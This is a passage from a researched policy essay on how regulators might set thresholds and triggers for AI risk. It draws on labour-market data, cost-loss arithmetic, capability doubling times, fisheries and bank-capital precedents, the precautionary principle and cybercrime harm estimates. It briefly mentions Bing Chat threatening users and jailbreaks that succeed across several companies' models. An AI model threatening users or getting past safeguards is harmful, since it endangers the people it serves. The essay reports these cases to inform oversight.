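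The study found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample. The decline among young people came mainly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work may explain much of the decline in junior hiring that others attribute to AI, because the same occupations are exposed to both. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, a large increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025.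 When they estimated the two effects together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The timing also supports their argument. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. A working paper by the economist Joshua Mask, summarised by Temple University (2026), likewise finds no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI and suggests that remote work is hurting young job seekers.

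Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. The table shows the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, after different adjustments. These estimates come from a set of firms observed since 2018 and use a different comparison from the 19 percent figure.

| Adjustment | Relative change | 95% interval |
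|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1 points | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| Remote work, education and exposure to interest rates | −8.0 points | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Remote work explains little of the gap in these data, but education explains about half of it. The education adjustment is hard to interpret because graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be affecting them because it is good at the formal knowledge that colleges teach. In the second case, the adjustment would remove part of the effect it was supposed to isolate.

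Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure how many young people the firms employ, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations relative to the American economy, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. The gap is still widening, which is a good reason to keep watching it, but the evidence does not yet support a trigger that assumes AI is the cause.

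Any trigger would also need a fixed formula. Earlier versions of the *Canaries* study had headline figures of 13 and then 16 percent, from a statistical model that adjusted for changes within firms. The latest version emphasises the simpler comparison, which gives 19 percent, so a regulator who read the three figures as one series would overstate the rise.

### Proposals for automatic support

Anthropic's framework proposes the most specific levels. It uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger and divides the response into tiers:

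| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments to people who have exhausted it or cannot find a first job, government measures to manage the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly with new taxes and a universal basic income |

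These are not yet complete triggers, because the framework does not specify how long unemployment must stay at a given level. "Historical peaks" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to April 2020, when unemployment reached almost 15 percent, or to 1933, when it is thought to have reached about 25 percent.

The change that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe would barely affect the unemployment rate. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of their sample, and growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses, so total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9 percent. That loss is less than 0.2 percent of all employment in the sample. Anthropic also recommends watching participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income, but sets no thresholds for them.

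Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, proposed an "AI dividend" in April 2026 while running for Congress. According to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), it would pay Americans directly "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", with money from a tax on AI use, public stakes in AI companies and changes to the tax code. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* lists the conditions that could start the payments: a sustained fall in labour force participation, wage compression in affected sectors, or rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth.

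These indicators would detect some harms that the unemployment rate does not reflect. If 4 million people lost their jobs and stopped looking for work, a labour force of 160 million with 7 million unemployed would shrink to 156 million, and the unemployment rate would rise only from 4.4 to 4.5 percent. But participation also falls when a population ages, so the rule would need a baseline adjusted for age. The plan is meant to replace political discretion with real-world conditions, which is possible only if Congress specifies the levels, periods and data sources beforehand.

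OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* likewise recommends cash, training and wage insurance that expand when AI-driven disruption exceeds "defined thresholds", but leaves others to define those thresholds. Existing programmes may not suit this purpose. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues that unemployment insurance exists to replace lost income temporarily and soften recessions, not to support an economy through structural change.

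Whether a trigger has to identify AI as the cause depends on the response it triggers. A graduate without work needs income whether the reason is AI, remote work or high interest rates, so a rule for income support can use employment data alone. A tax on AI use or a limit on how fast companies adopt it would need evidence that AI is responsible, since it would otherwise impose costs without helping the people affected.

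### Attribution, delay and access to data

It should be easier to attribute distress among users to a chatbot than to attribute changes in employment to AI. A developer can give a new model to a random half of its users and compare how often the two groups show signs of distress. This would measure the effect of the new model, though not the effect of using a chatbot at all. Economists cannot randomly assign AI to half the labour market, so they have to separate its effects from those of other changes in the same occupations.

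Chatbot monitoring could also be much faster than the Sahm rule. Developers can classify conversations within days, while the rule needs several months of unemployment figures. Payroll records arrive sooner than many official statistics, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* uses them to track employment by experience and exposure to AI. But researchers still disagree about what caused an employment decline that began in 2022. Early warning matters for jobs too, because a young person who misses out on an entry-level job may find it hard to catch up later.

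Access to data is the larger obstacle for chatbots, because only the developers hold the conversations. For jobs, public agencies and payroll companies hold detailed employment records but know little about which firms use AI and for what. The University of Warwick's *Remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls for detailed workplace data on AI adoption so that researchers can separate its effects from those of remote work. Anthropic has proposed that governments require AI developers and other firms, itself included, to report how they deploy AI and how it affects their workforce.

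A regulator could ask for this information now, before anyone agrees on what level should trigger action. For chatbots, it could require regular counts from an unchanged classifier and let independent clinicians check a sample. For jobs, it could add questions about AI use to existing employer surveys. Each year without these records leaves less data from before widespread AI use to serve as a baseline.

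## Where to set the threshold

A regulator with a good indicator still has to choose the level at which to act. If the level is too low, false alarms waste money and erode trust, and if it is too high, the response comes too late. The right level depends on what the response costs, how much harm it prevents, how long it takes and how reliable the indicator is.

### When a response is worth its cost

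Let *p* be the probability of a harm, *L* the loss it would cause, *C* the cost of a response and *e* the share of the loss that the response would prevent. On average, the response prevents a loss of *p* × *e* × *L*. It is worth its cost when this exceeds *C*, which means when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*).

Suppose restricting access to a model costs $200 million, a catastrophe would cost $20 billion, and the restriction would prevent half of that loss. The regulator should act once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 2 percent.

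The loss from a harm without precedent may be very hard to estimate. If it could be five times smaller or larger than estimated, the threshold ranges from 10 percent to 0.4 percent. Researchers dispute whether such numbers mean anything when there are no past cases. A regulator who considers all three losses equally likely should use their average, about $41 billion, which gives a threshold of about 1 percent. This uncertainty is therefore a reason to act earlier, as long as the largest figure is realistic.

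The next table applies the rule to three responses to the same $20 billion risk, with invented costs.

| Response | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Worth its cost above |
|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent testing and reporting | $2 million | 5% | 0.2% |
| Restricted access | $200 million | 50% | 2% |
| A halt to the model's release | $4 billion | 80% | 25% |

If the loss were five times larger, all three thresholds would be five times lower, but their order would stay the same. A regulator can therefore set low thresholds for cheap responses and high thresholds for costly ones without knowing the size of the loss. This supports separating monitoring thresholds from triggers for restriction.

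The table compares each response with doing nothing. If access is already restricted, a halt prevents only a further 30 percent of the loss, or $6 billion, and is worth its cost only if the probability of the loss is above 67 percent.

Under this rule, a company and a regulator may choose different thresholds from the same evidence. A developer that pays the full $200 million for restricting access but would bear only a tenth of the loss has reason to wait until the probability reaches 20 percent.

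### Why most alarms may be false

A regulator has to infer the probability of harm from a test. That estimate depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the danger is before anyone runs the test.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. It flags 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so only about 16 percent of the models it flags are dangerous (18 ÷ 116).

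Acting on every alarm can still make sense. Each of the 18 dangerous models would otherwise cause a $20 billion loss, and restricting access prevents half of it. Restricting all 116 flagged models would therefore prevent an average of $180 billion in losses, at a cost of $23.2 billion. A halt would not be justified, since 16 percent of the flagged models are dangerous, which is below the 25 percent threshold.

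A second test with the same error rates would flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous models and about 10 of the 98 safe ones. A model flagged by both tests therefore has a 62 percent chance of being dangerous. That would justify a halt if the only alternative were to do nothing, but not if restricted access were already in place. Requiring two alarms also raises the share of dangerous models that are missed from 10 to 19 percent. These figures hold only if the tests' errors are independent, which is unlikely if both tests use similar questions.

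For AI, evaluators can estimate how often a test raises false alarms by running it on older models that people have used for years without serious harm. They cannot measure how often it catches a real danger, because they have no model that has caused the harm. The 90 percent in the example would have to come from expert judgement.

### How early a trigger has to fire

A response also takes time, and models keep improving while people prepare it. If an indicator doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*r*/*d*) during a response that takes *r* months. To finish before the indicator reaches the dangerous level, the regulator has to start when it is at

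dangerous level × 2^(−*r*/*d*).

METR publishes the best-known doubling times for AI, based on how long humans need for tasks that AI agents complete 50 percent of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and at 89 days since 2024. In March, METR lowered its recent task-length estimates by up to 20 percent, so 89 days is probably somewhat too short. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time. Anthropic gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*.

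The table shows where the trigger would be for a response that takes 12 months. The last column assumes that the danger begins when agents can complete tasks that take 160 hours, about a month of work.

| Doubling time | Share of the dangerous level | Trigger for a danger at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 1/3 | 49 hours |
| 4 months | 1/8 | 20 hours |
| 89 days | about 1/17 | 9 hours |

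In May 2026, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Triggers at 49 or 20 hours would therefore be too high for its tests to measure reliably, even though the danger would still be some way off at those levels.

The response time has to include the whole period from when a model crosses the trigger to when the safeguard is in place. If a developer tests its models every three months, takes one month to decide and needs eight months to build the safeguard, the response takes up to 12 months. If the developer builds the safeguard in advance and can switch it on within three months of a crossing, the trigger can rise from 1/8 to about 3/5 of the dangerous level, assuming the measured level doubles every four months. The higher trigger should also cause fewer false alarms.

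A slow, expensive response has to start early, when the probability of harm may still be low, but its cost is justified only if that probability is high. The regulator can resolve this conflict by ordering cheap preparations early, such as designing the safeguard and rehearsing its use, and keeping the expensive part for a higher threshold.

A late trigger also makes the response less useful. If only a tenth of the loss is still preventable when the restriction takes effect, the cost-loss rule gives a threshold of 10 percent instead of 2 percent. A regulator who waits for better evidence may therefore have a weaker case for acting, even though the danger has grown.

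### The fisheries margin

The lead-time formula assumes that the regulator can measure the indicator exactly. Fisheries scientists have a standard way to allow for measurement error, because nobody can count the fish in the sea. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fishing in the north-east Atlantic, sets a limit for many stocks. Below this weight of spawning fish, there is a high risk that the stock will produce too few young. ICES then adds a safety margin:

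precautionary level = limit × exp(1.645σ).

Here σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated stock, which is close to the percentage error when σ is small. In a normal distribution, 5 percent of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. Magnusson's *Bpa*, a page of software documentation, credits the formula to ICES's 2017 guidelines and explains that it is meant to let scientists be at least 95 percent sure that the true stock is above the limit when the estimated stock is at or above the precautionary level.

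For a limit of 100,000 tonnes and a σ of 0.2, the precautionary level is 139,000 tonnes. If σ doubles to 0.4, the level rises to 193,000 tonnes. Poorer data therefore lead to earlier action, which gives the fishing industry a reason to support better surveys. For most stocks, the precautionary level is also a trigger, and ICES advises less fishing when the estimated stock falls below it.

An AI trigger could include a similar margin. Because the danger lies above the threshold instead of below it, the regulator would divide the trigger by exp(1.645σ). If σ were 0.3, a trigger at 1/8 of the dangerous level would fall to about 1/13.

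The margin allows for error in the estimate of the fish stock's size, but not in the limit. In *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF1)*, Albertsen, Bartolino and colleagues (2022) found this to be a serious weakness. For about half the stocks they analysed, the limit was below 10 percent of what the stock would weigh without fishing. A common method sets the limit at the smallest stock size on record, which shows only how far the stock has already fallen.

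They then simulated 68 stocks under ICES's rule and several alternatives. When the assumed relationship between the number of adult fish and the number of young was wrong, the ICES rule was the least robust, with the smallest long-term catches and the highest risk of falling below the limit. It did notably better for stocks where a second safeguard took effect, which caps fishing to keep the long-term risk of falling below the limit within 5 percent.

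Albertsen and colleagues proposed setting many limits at 10 to 25 percent of the unfished stock. But Lordan, Orio and colleagues report in *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF2)* (2022) that a second meeting two months later reached no consensus. One objection was that people have fished some European stocks, such as North Sea cod, for so long that nobody knows how large they would be without fishing.

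Even agreed limits need regular revision. ICES generally considers its reference points for sustainable catches valid for no more than 5 to 10 years, because predators, prey and climate also affect fish stocks (*Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities 2022*, 2022).

AI regulators would be in a weaker position than fisheries scientists, who have decades of stock estimates and still disagree about the limit. Regulators could estimate σ by repeating a test many times. But if the dangerous level is a guess, even a precise margin around it would protect only against errors in the test.

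### Fitting a threshold to past banking crises

Bank supervisors have been able to base a threshold on past disasters. After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced the *countercyclical capital buffer*. This is extra capital that banks build up while lending grows too fast and can use to absorb losses when the system comes under stress.

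Its main indicator is the *credit-to-GDP gap*. Supervisors divide the total debt of households and companies by GDP, then subtract the ratio's long-term trend. In the second quarter of 2007, British debt was 145.5 percent of GDP and the trend was 134.6 percent, so the gap was 10.9 percentage points.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) suggests no buffer when the credit-to-GDP gap is below 2 percentage points, and the normal maximum of 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets when the gap is above 10 points. Between 2 and 10 points, the buffer rises in a straight line. The Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* uses the formula 0.3125 × gap − 0.625, which gives a buffer of 1.25 percent for a gap of 6 points.

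The Committee chose the two thresholds by setting conditions and checking them against 24 banking crises. Banks get a year to raise capital, so the gap had to cross the lower threshold at least two to three years before a crisis. That threshold also had to be high enough that banks would not need extra capital in normal times. The upper threshold had to be low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before a major crisis.

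The table gives the average gap in the years before some of these crises.

| Crisis | Three years before | Two years before | Year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2007 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| United Kingdom, 2007 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Japan, 1992 | 11.8 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| South Africa, 1989 | −1.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Switzerland, 2007 | −4.8 | −1.9 | 1.2 |
| Germany, 2007 | −7.4 | −7.6 | −11.2 |

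The British gap first passed 2 points in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the crisis. But in 4 of the 24 crises, the average gap stayed below 2 points in each of the three preceding years. The Committee attributes three of these, including the German and Swiss cases, to banks' exposures abroad, which a measure of domestic debt does not include. There were also false alarms, such as in Germany, where the gap was high in the late 1990s. German banks came under severe strain soon afterwards, but no full crisis followed.

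This record also overstates how well the thresholds work, because the Committee tested them on the same crises it had used to choose them. The gap is a poor guide to when the danger has passed. In Britain it kept rising after the crisis began and reached 23.8 points in early 2009, partly because GDP was falling. The Committee therefore advises supervisors to use other signs, such as banks' losses, to decide when to release the buffer.

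### What happened to the gap in real time

Supervisors have to estimate the trend without later data. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the US credit-to-GDP gap as it would have been calculated at each date with the gap calculated from the complete data. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. They came mainly from re-estimating the trend, because a rise that looks unusual at first can turn out, after several more years of data, to be part of a lasting one. Corrections to the debt and GDP figures explained little of the difference.

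Edge and Meisenzahl counted an alarm whenever the gap between the credit-to-GDP ratio and its trend was in the top tenth of its values up to that date. Later data confirmed at most 40 percent of these alarms, and almost none for some ways of calculating the trend. Two of the false alarms came in late 2001 and the spring of 2003. If supervisors had required a 2 percent capital buffer in late 2001, and banks had wanted to stay a further 1 percent above the new minimum, the banks would have been $58.8 billion short of capital. They cite an estimate that banks lend $1.86 less for every dollar of capital they lack, which implies about $109 billion less lending just after a recession.

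These findings are weaker evidence against the 2-point and 10-point thresholds than they seem. The Committee fitted both to gaps it had calculated only from data up to each date, so those gaps already included errors in estimating the trend. A trigger's usefulness depends on whether the gap rises before crises, and later revisions do not change what supervisors would have seen at the time. Drehmann and a co-author (2014) make a related defence in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, where they accept many criticisms but find that the gap is a robust single indicator across many countries and crises.

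*Credit Cycles and the Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (SEACEN Centre, 2018), a study of eight Asian economies, found that the size of the buffer also depended on the measure of credit and the method of calculating the trend.

Supervisors therefore treat the gap as one input to their judgement. The Committee lets them set a different buffer from the one the formula suggests, but they must explain their decision publicly. They have used this freedom. ECB (2019) reports that when euro area authorities announced increases in 2018, only France and Slovakia had a gap above 2 points.

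### Bank-style buffers for AI

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a similar system for AI models that companies use internally. He argues that companies often deploy their most capable models there first, and that few rules apply. He is particularly concerned about dangers that build up at several companies at once, such as a jailbreak that works on all their models. Instead of holding capital, a company with riskier models would have to do more safety work, for example by commissioning independent audits, isolating the models from networks or deploying them more slowly. Three measures would determine how much:

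- *Effective Compute-at-Risk* is a model's effective training compute multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously it can act and one for how many systems and users it could affect.
- *Cumulative Red-Team Hours* is the time that experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and for deeper access to the model.
- The *Alignment Robustness Score* runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently the model behaves safely when people try to mislead it or give it long tasks.

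A *Capability Surge Index* is the counterpart of the credit gap. It tracks how fast the combined Compute-at-Risk of the most important companies is growing, along with benchmark trends and crossings of dangerous-capability thresholds. A public coordinator would have to respond to the index openly but could still set a different buffer, as bank supervisors can.

Mehta's index could be misleading because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading model in the industry, which always scores 1. Suppose three companies have models of equal size, autonomy and reach, so each contributes the same amount to the total. If one company doubles its model's autonomy, that model still scores 1 on autonomy and the other two fall to 0.5. The combined Compute-at-Risk then drops by a third, although the danger has grown. Benchmark trends or a capability test might still reveal the change, but a fixed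 scale would avoid the error.

Relaxing the buffers in calm periods also poses a problem, though Mehta recommends it partly because rules that can loosen are more likely to survive changes of government. The risk can decline after a credit boom ends, since borrowers may pay off some of their debts, but existing AI models remain as capable as before when progress slows. A slower pace gives developers more time to build safeguards, which could justify shorter waiting periods between models but not weaker safeguards on a model that is already dangerous.

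Mehta draws useful lessons from banking, where firms that calculate their own risks have an incentive to choose favourable assumptions. The latest Basel rules therefore do not let a bank's own figure fall below 72.5 percent of a standard calculation. He proposes standard scoring tables for AI for the same reason, and wants companies to publish both their own figure and the standard one. He acknowledges that, unlike in banking, nobody can audit capability as they would a balance sheet, no market continuously prices a laboratory's risk, and no central bank can step in after a failure.

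The greatest difficulty is calibration. The Basel Committee could check its thresholds against 24 crises, but there are no AI crises to check against. Mehta has not tested his measures empirically and describes them as something to "be calibrated and falsified" in pilot exercises. Teams would respond to simulated events, such as an insider trying to steal a model, while observers record how long it takes to sort reports and put safeguards in place. The exercises would provide a realistic value for *r* in the lead-time formula, but would not show how high the Capability Surge Index can rise before a disaster becomes likely.

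More real incidents may not fill this gap. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models cyberattacks on the financial system and finds that past incidents come from attackers who avoid the targets whose failure would bring down the whole system. A threshold fitted to those incidents would therefore be a biased guide to the worst case. The paper instead recommends reverse stress testing, in which analysts start from a collapse and work backwards to the attack that could cause it. This is close to deriving an indicator from a scenario, and it depends just as much on expert judgement.

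Mehta's proposal also includes a kind of signal that needs much less calibration. The coordinator would look for the same type of jailbreak succeeding against models from at least two companies within a reporting period, or for several companies crossing a dangerous-capability threshold at about the same time. A regulator can act on either observation without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, if the response is only to warn the other companies and request more tests. The buffer measures could also start as monitoring thresholds that lead to closer examination. Companies and regulators would then collect several years of scores before using them to decide how much safety work a company must do.

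## Precaution and false precision

Regulators who set a threshold without past cases can make two opposite mistakes. They can wait for proof that only a disaster would supply, or adopt a number that nobody can support. The precautionary principle from environmental law addresses the first mistake. The economist Charles Manski and the policy researcher Andy Stirling have written about the second.

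### Weak and strong precaution

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is the best-known weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, states that face threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for delay but does not require any particular action.

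Strong versions of the precautionary principle require action. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, written by scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners, calls for precautions whenever an activity raises a threat of harm, even if no one has fully established cause and effect. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under this rule, an AI developer would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

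The European Commission's *Communication on the precautionary principle* (2000) reserves the principle for cases in which scientists have identified a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat similar cases alike, and be based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Officials should review the measures as new data arrive and may assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The Commission also rejected zero risk as a goal and treated the acceptable level of risk as a political decision.

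Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A ban on genetically modified crops might prevent ecological damage but leave people hungry. A regulator who must avoid every possible harm can therefore neither allow the crops nor ban them. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others. AI models that are good at hacking raise the same problem. Releasing one could help criminals, but withholding it could keep defenders from finding security flaws and fixing them.

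The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that requiring proportionality removes the contradiction. Proportionality has two parts. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also count against that precaution. *Efficiency* requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test.

If regulators act to prevent every conceivable catastrophe, they cannot consistently halt the hacking model, because halting it might conceivably lead to a catastrophe too. They could demand better evidence of danger, which might exist for only one of the two threats, or they could look for a measure that avoids both. They might, for example, give vetted defenders access to the model while keeping it from the public.

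Steel's reply answers the charge of incoherence, but regulators still have to judge which threats are plausible enough to count, which is usually the point in dispute when a harm has no precedent. Sunstein accepted the weak form of the precautionary principle and favoured extra caution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He and Steel therefore disagree most about strict rules that impose high costs.

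### Numbers that claim too much

Manski uses the term *incredible certitude* for exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. His *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) cites a US Congressional Budget Office forecast that the 2010 health care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The headline figure came without a range, although the result depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would react. Manski recommends reporting ranges, and points out that stronger assumptions make conclusions more exact but less credible.

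Stirling's *Keep it complex* (2010) explains when an exact figure is appropriate. It distinguishes four states of knowledge, and there are examples of each in AI.

| | People agree on the outcomes | People dispute the outcomes or do not know them |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities are known | **Risk:** losses from ordinary phishing emails | **Ambiguity:** emotional attachment to chatbots, which some users value |
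| Probabilities are unknown | **Uncertainty:** a biological attack by a novice | **Ignorance:** routes to loss of control that nobody has imagined |

A single figure for expected harm needs both a probability and an agreed measure of the outcome, so it suits only the case Stirling calls risk. In the other three cases, he wants advisers to set out several reasonable answers and the assumptions behind each.

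### The dispute over evidence

People who want AI policy to rest on firm evidence share Manski's worry about unsupported numbers. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject attempts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to keep existing rules until they understand what AI adds to the risks of ordinary computer systems.

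The strongest version of this argument is that a restriction based on a guess burdens users and developers immediately, while nobody can check whether it prevented anything. If regulators attach a number to the guess, courts and companies may treat the guess as a finding. Bommasani and colleagues' proposal for a high standard of evidence applies to such rules, which commit a government heavily.

Casper and colleagues reply that waiting may not produce the evidence, because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study effects that are easy to measure, and many of them work for AI companies or receive money from them.

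As a historical warning, Casper and colleagues ask readers to match three statements to their sources. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer used similar language against action on climate change. The third statement comes from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047.

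The tobacco comparison shows that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that the call is wrong in this case. By 1965, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, whereas nobody has recorded a mass-casualty attack that depended on AI. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the early warnings proved right. To judge how far regulators should trust such warnings, one would also have to count the warnings that proved wrong.

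Their distinction between two kinds of regulation is more persuasive. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while *process* regulation limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

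Casper and colleagues list 15 process goals, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures and incident reports. Companies are unlikely to produce such records on their own, because lawyers often advise them not to write down dangers in documents that a court might later see. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that the United Kingdom had only one of the 15 in place, which was a government institute for AI safety. California's SB 53 has since required several of the others.

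One objection is that this information could lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that it would do so only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. That is a good answer for inexpensive duties, but some process rules are expensive. A developer that had to complete a two-month laboratory trial before every release would face something close to a temporary ban. The evidence a regulator needs to impose a duty should therefore depend on what the duty costs, as under the cost-loss rule, and not on whether it counts as process.

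### Should thresholds state expected harm?

Other industries often state directly how much risk they accept. American aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung examine such limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which appeared in 2024. They call a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm a *risk threshold*, and recommend using it in three steps:

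1. A company or, preferably, a regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, for instance a certain yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people.
2. Analysts use a model of the risk to estimate which AI capability would exceed that limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back below it.
3. The company uses that capability as its threshold when it decides whether to release a model.

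This would give capability thresholds a justification that many now lack. It would also let a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons equally, by measuring both in deaths or dollars. A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. A strict limit on estimated risk would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy they suggest is to have different experts make the estimates for different stages of an attack, so that no one can easily skew the overall estimate.

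Better estimates would not settle how much risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances allows a yearly probability of one in a million, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels allows one in 100 billion. The limits differ by a factor of 100,000, even though these accidents are far better understood than AI catastrophes.

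Expected harm is also the same for one accident that kills 1,000 people as for 100 accidents that kill ten each, but many regulators consider the single large accident worse. The Dutch nuclear limit is a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for accidents with 10 deaths and one in a billion for accidents with 1,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths at the limit is 100 times lower for the larger accident (1,000 × 10^−9 against 10 × 10^−5). A threshold stated only as expected harm cannot reflect this preference, so a regulator who shares it should set separate limits for different sizes of disaster.

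Koessler and colleagues want analysts to state the increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Anterola and colleagues instead propose a trigger for biological weapons based on a ratio, such as a doubling of the chance of success. A ratio is easier to estimate when nobody knows the baseline risk, but it doesn't show how much harm the doubling would add.

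### A $68 billion estimate for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues used a risk model like that of Murray and colleagues to try to calculate the expected harm from cyberattacks. They estimated the yearly harm from each type of attack with and without AI and added up the differences.

Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate draws on two victim surveys and on spending on cyber defence. The FBI's count of $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024 is far lower, because many victims report nothing and the FBI receives mainly American complaints. Anterola and colleagues assumed the other inputs, including how much AI increases each type of attack.

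The calculation gives $67.9 billion of additional harm a year if a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview is available to the public. The table shows how changing one assumption affects this estimate. The figures for other baselines follow because the result is proportional to the baseline.

| Assumption | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|
| Central case | $67.9 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
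| Baseline of $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
| AI defences cancel half the added harm from low-skill attacks | $43.1 billion |
| AI defences cancel all of it | $18.3 billion |

Every result is well above $1 billion, the figure that Anterola and colleagues borrow from SB 53 for comparison. They conclude that the harm from public access to such a model would exceed this benchmark for any baseline in the interval. But $1 billion is 0.2 percent of the central baseline, so a model that raised the cost of cybercrime by 0.3 percent would exceed the benchmark, as would one that doubled it. The statutory figure also refers to damage from a single incident, while most of the estimated harm comes from many small frauds. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and treat the benchmark as a rough reference.

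The calculation is more useful for showing auditors what to measure. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would give them (1 ÷ 67.9). Auditors could examine how often identity checks accept false accounts and how often users get around monitoring. Readers can also replace any input they doubt and see whether the conclusion changes.

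The model's ten types of attack add up to $500 billion, but this does not validate the model, because Anterola and colleagues chose the individual figures to produce that total. The model also gives no range for the final result. In places the paper states the harm to the nearest $10 million, although the interval for the baseline is $900 billion wide. Anterola and colleagues call the figures illustrative, and their proposed trigger, one complete attack on a simulated network, does not depend on them.

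Breach reports and insurance claims could eventually correct this model, but there are no such records for a biological version.

### Bayesian networks

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a method that shows the uncertainty. They criticise current company thresholds for treating a model as either risky or safe, and for using words such as "meaningful" and "significant" without defining them.

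Their alternative is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain, such as how convincing a model's phishing emails are. Arrows show which points affect others, and each point has a probability that depends on the points leading to it. When new evidence arrives, a computer updates the probabilities throughout the network.

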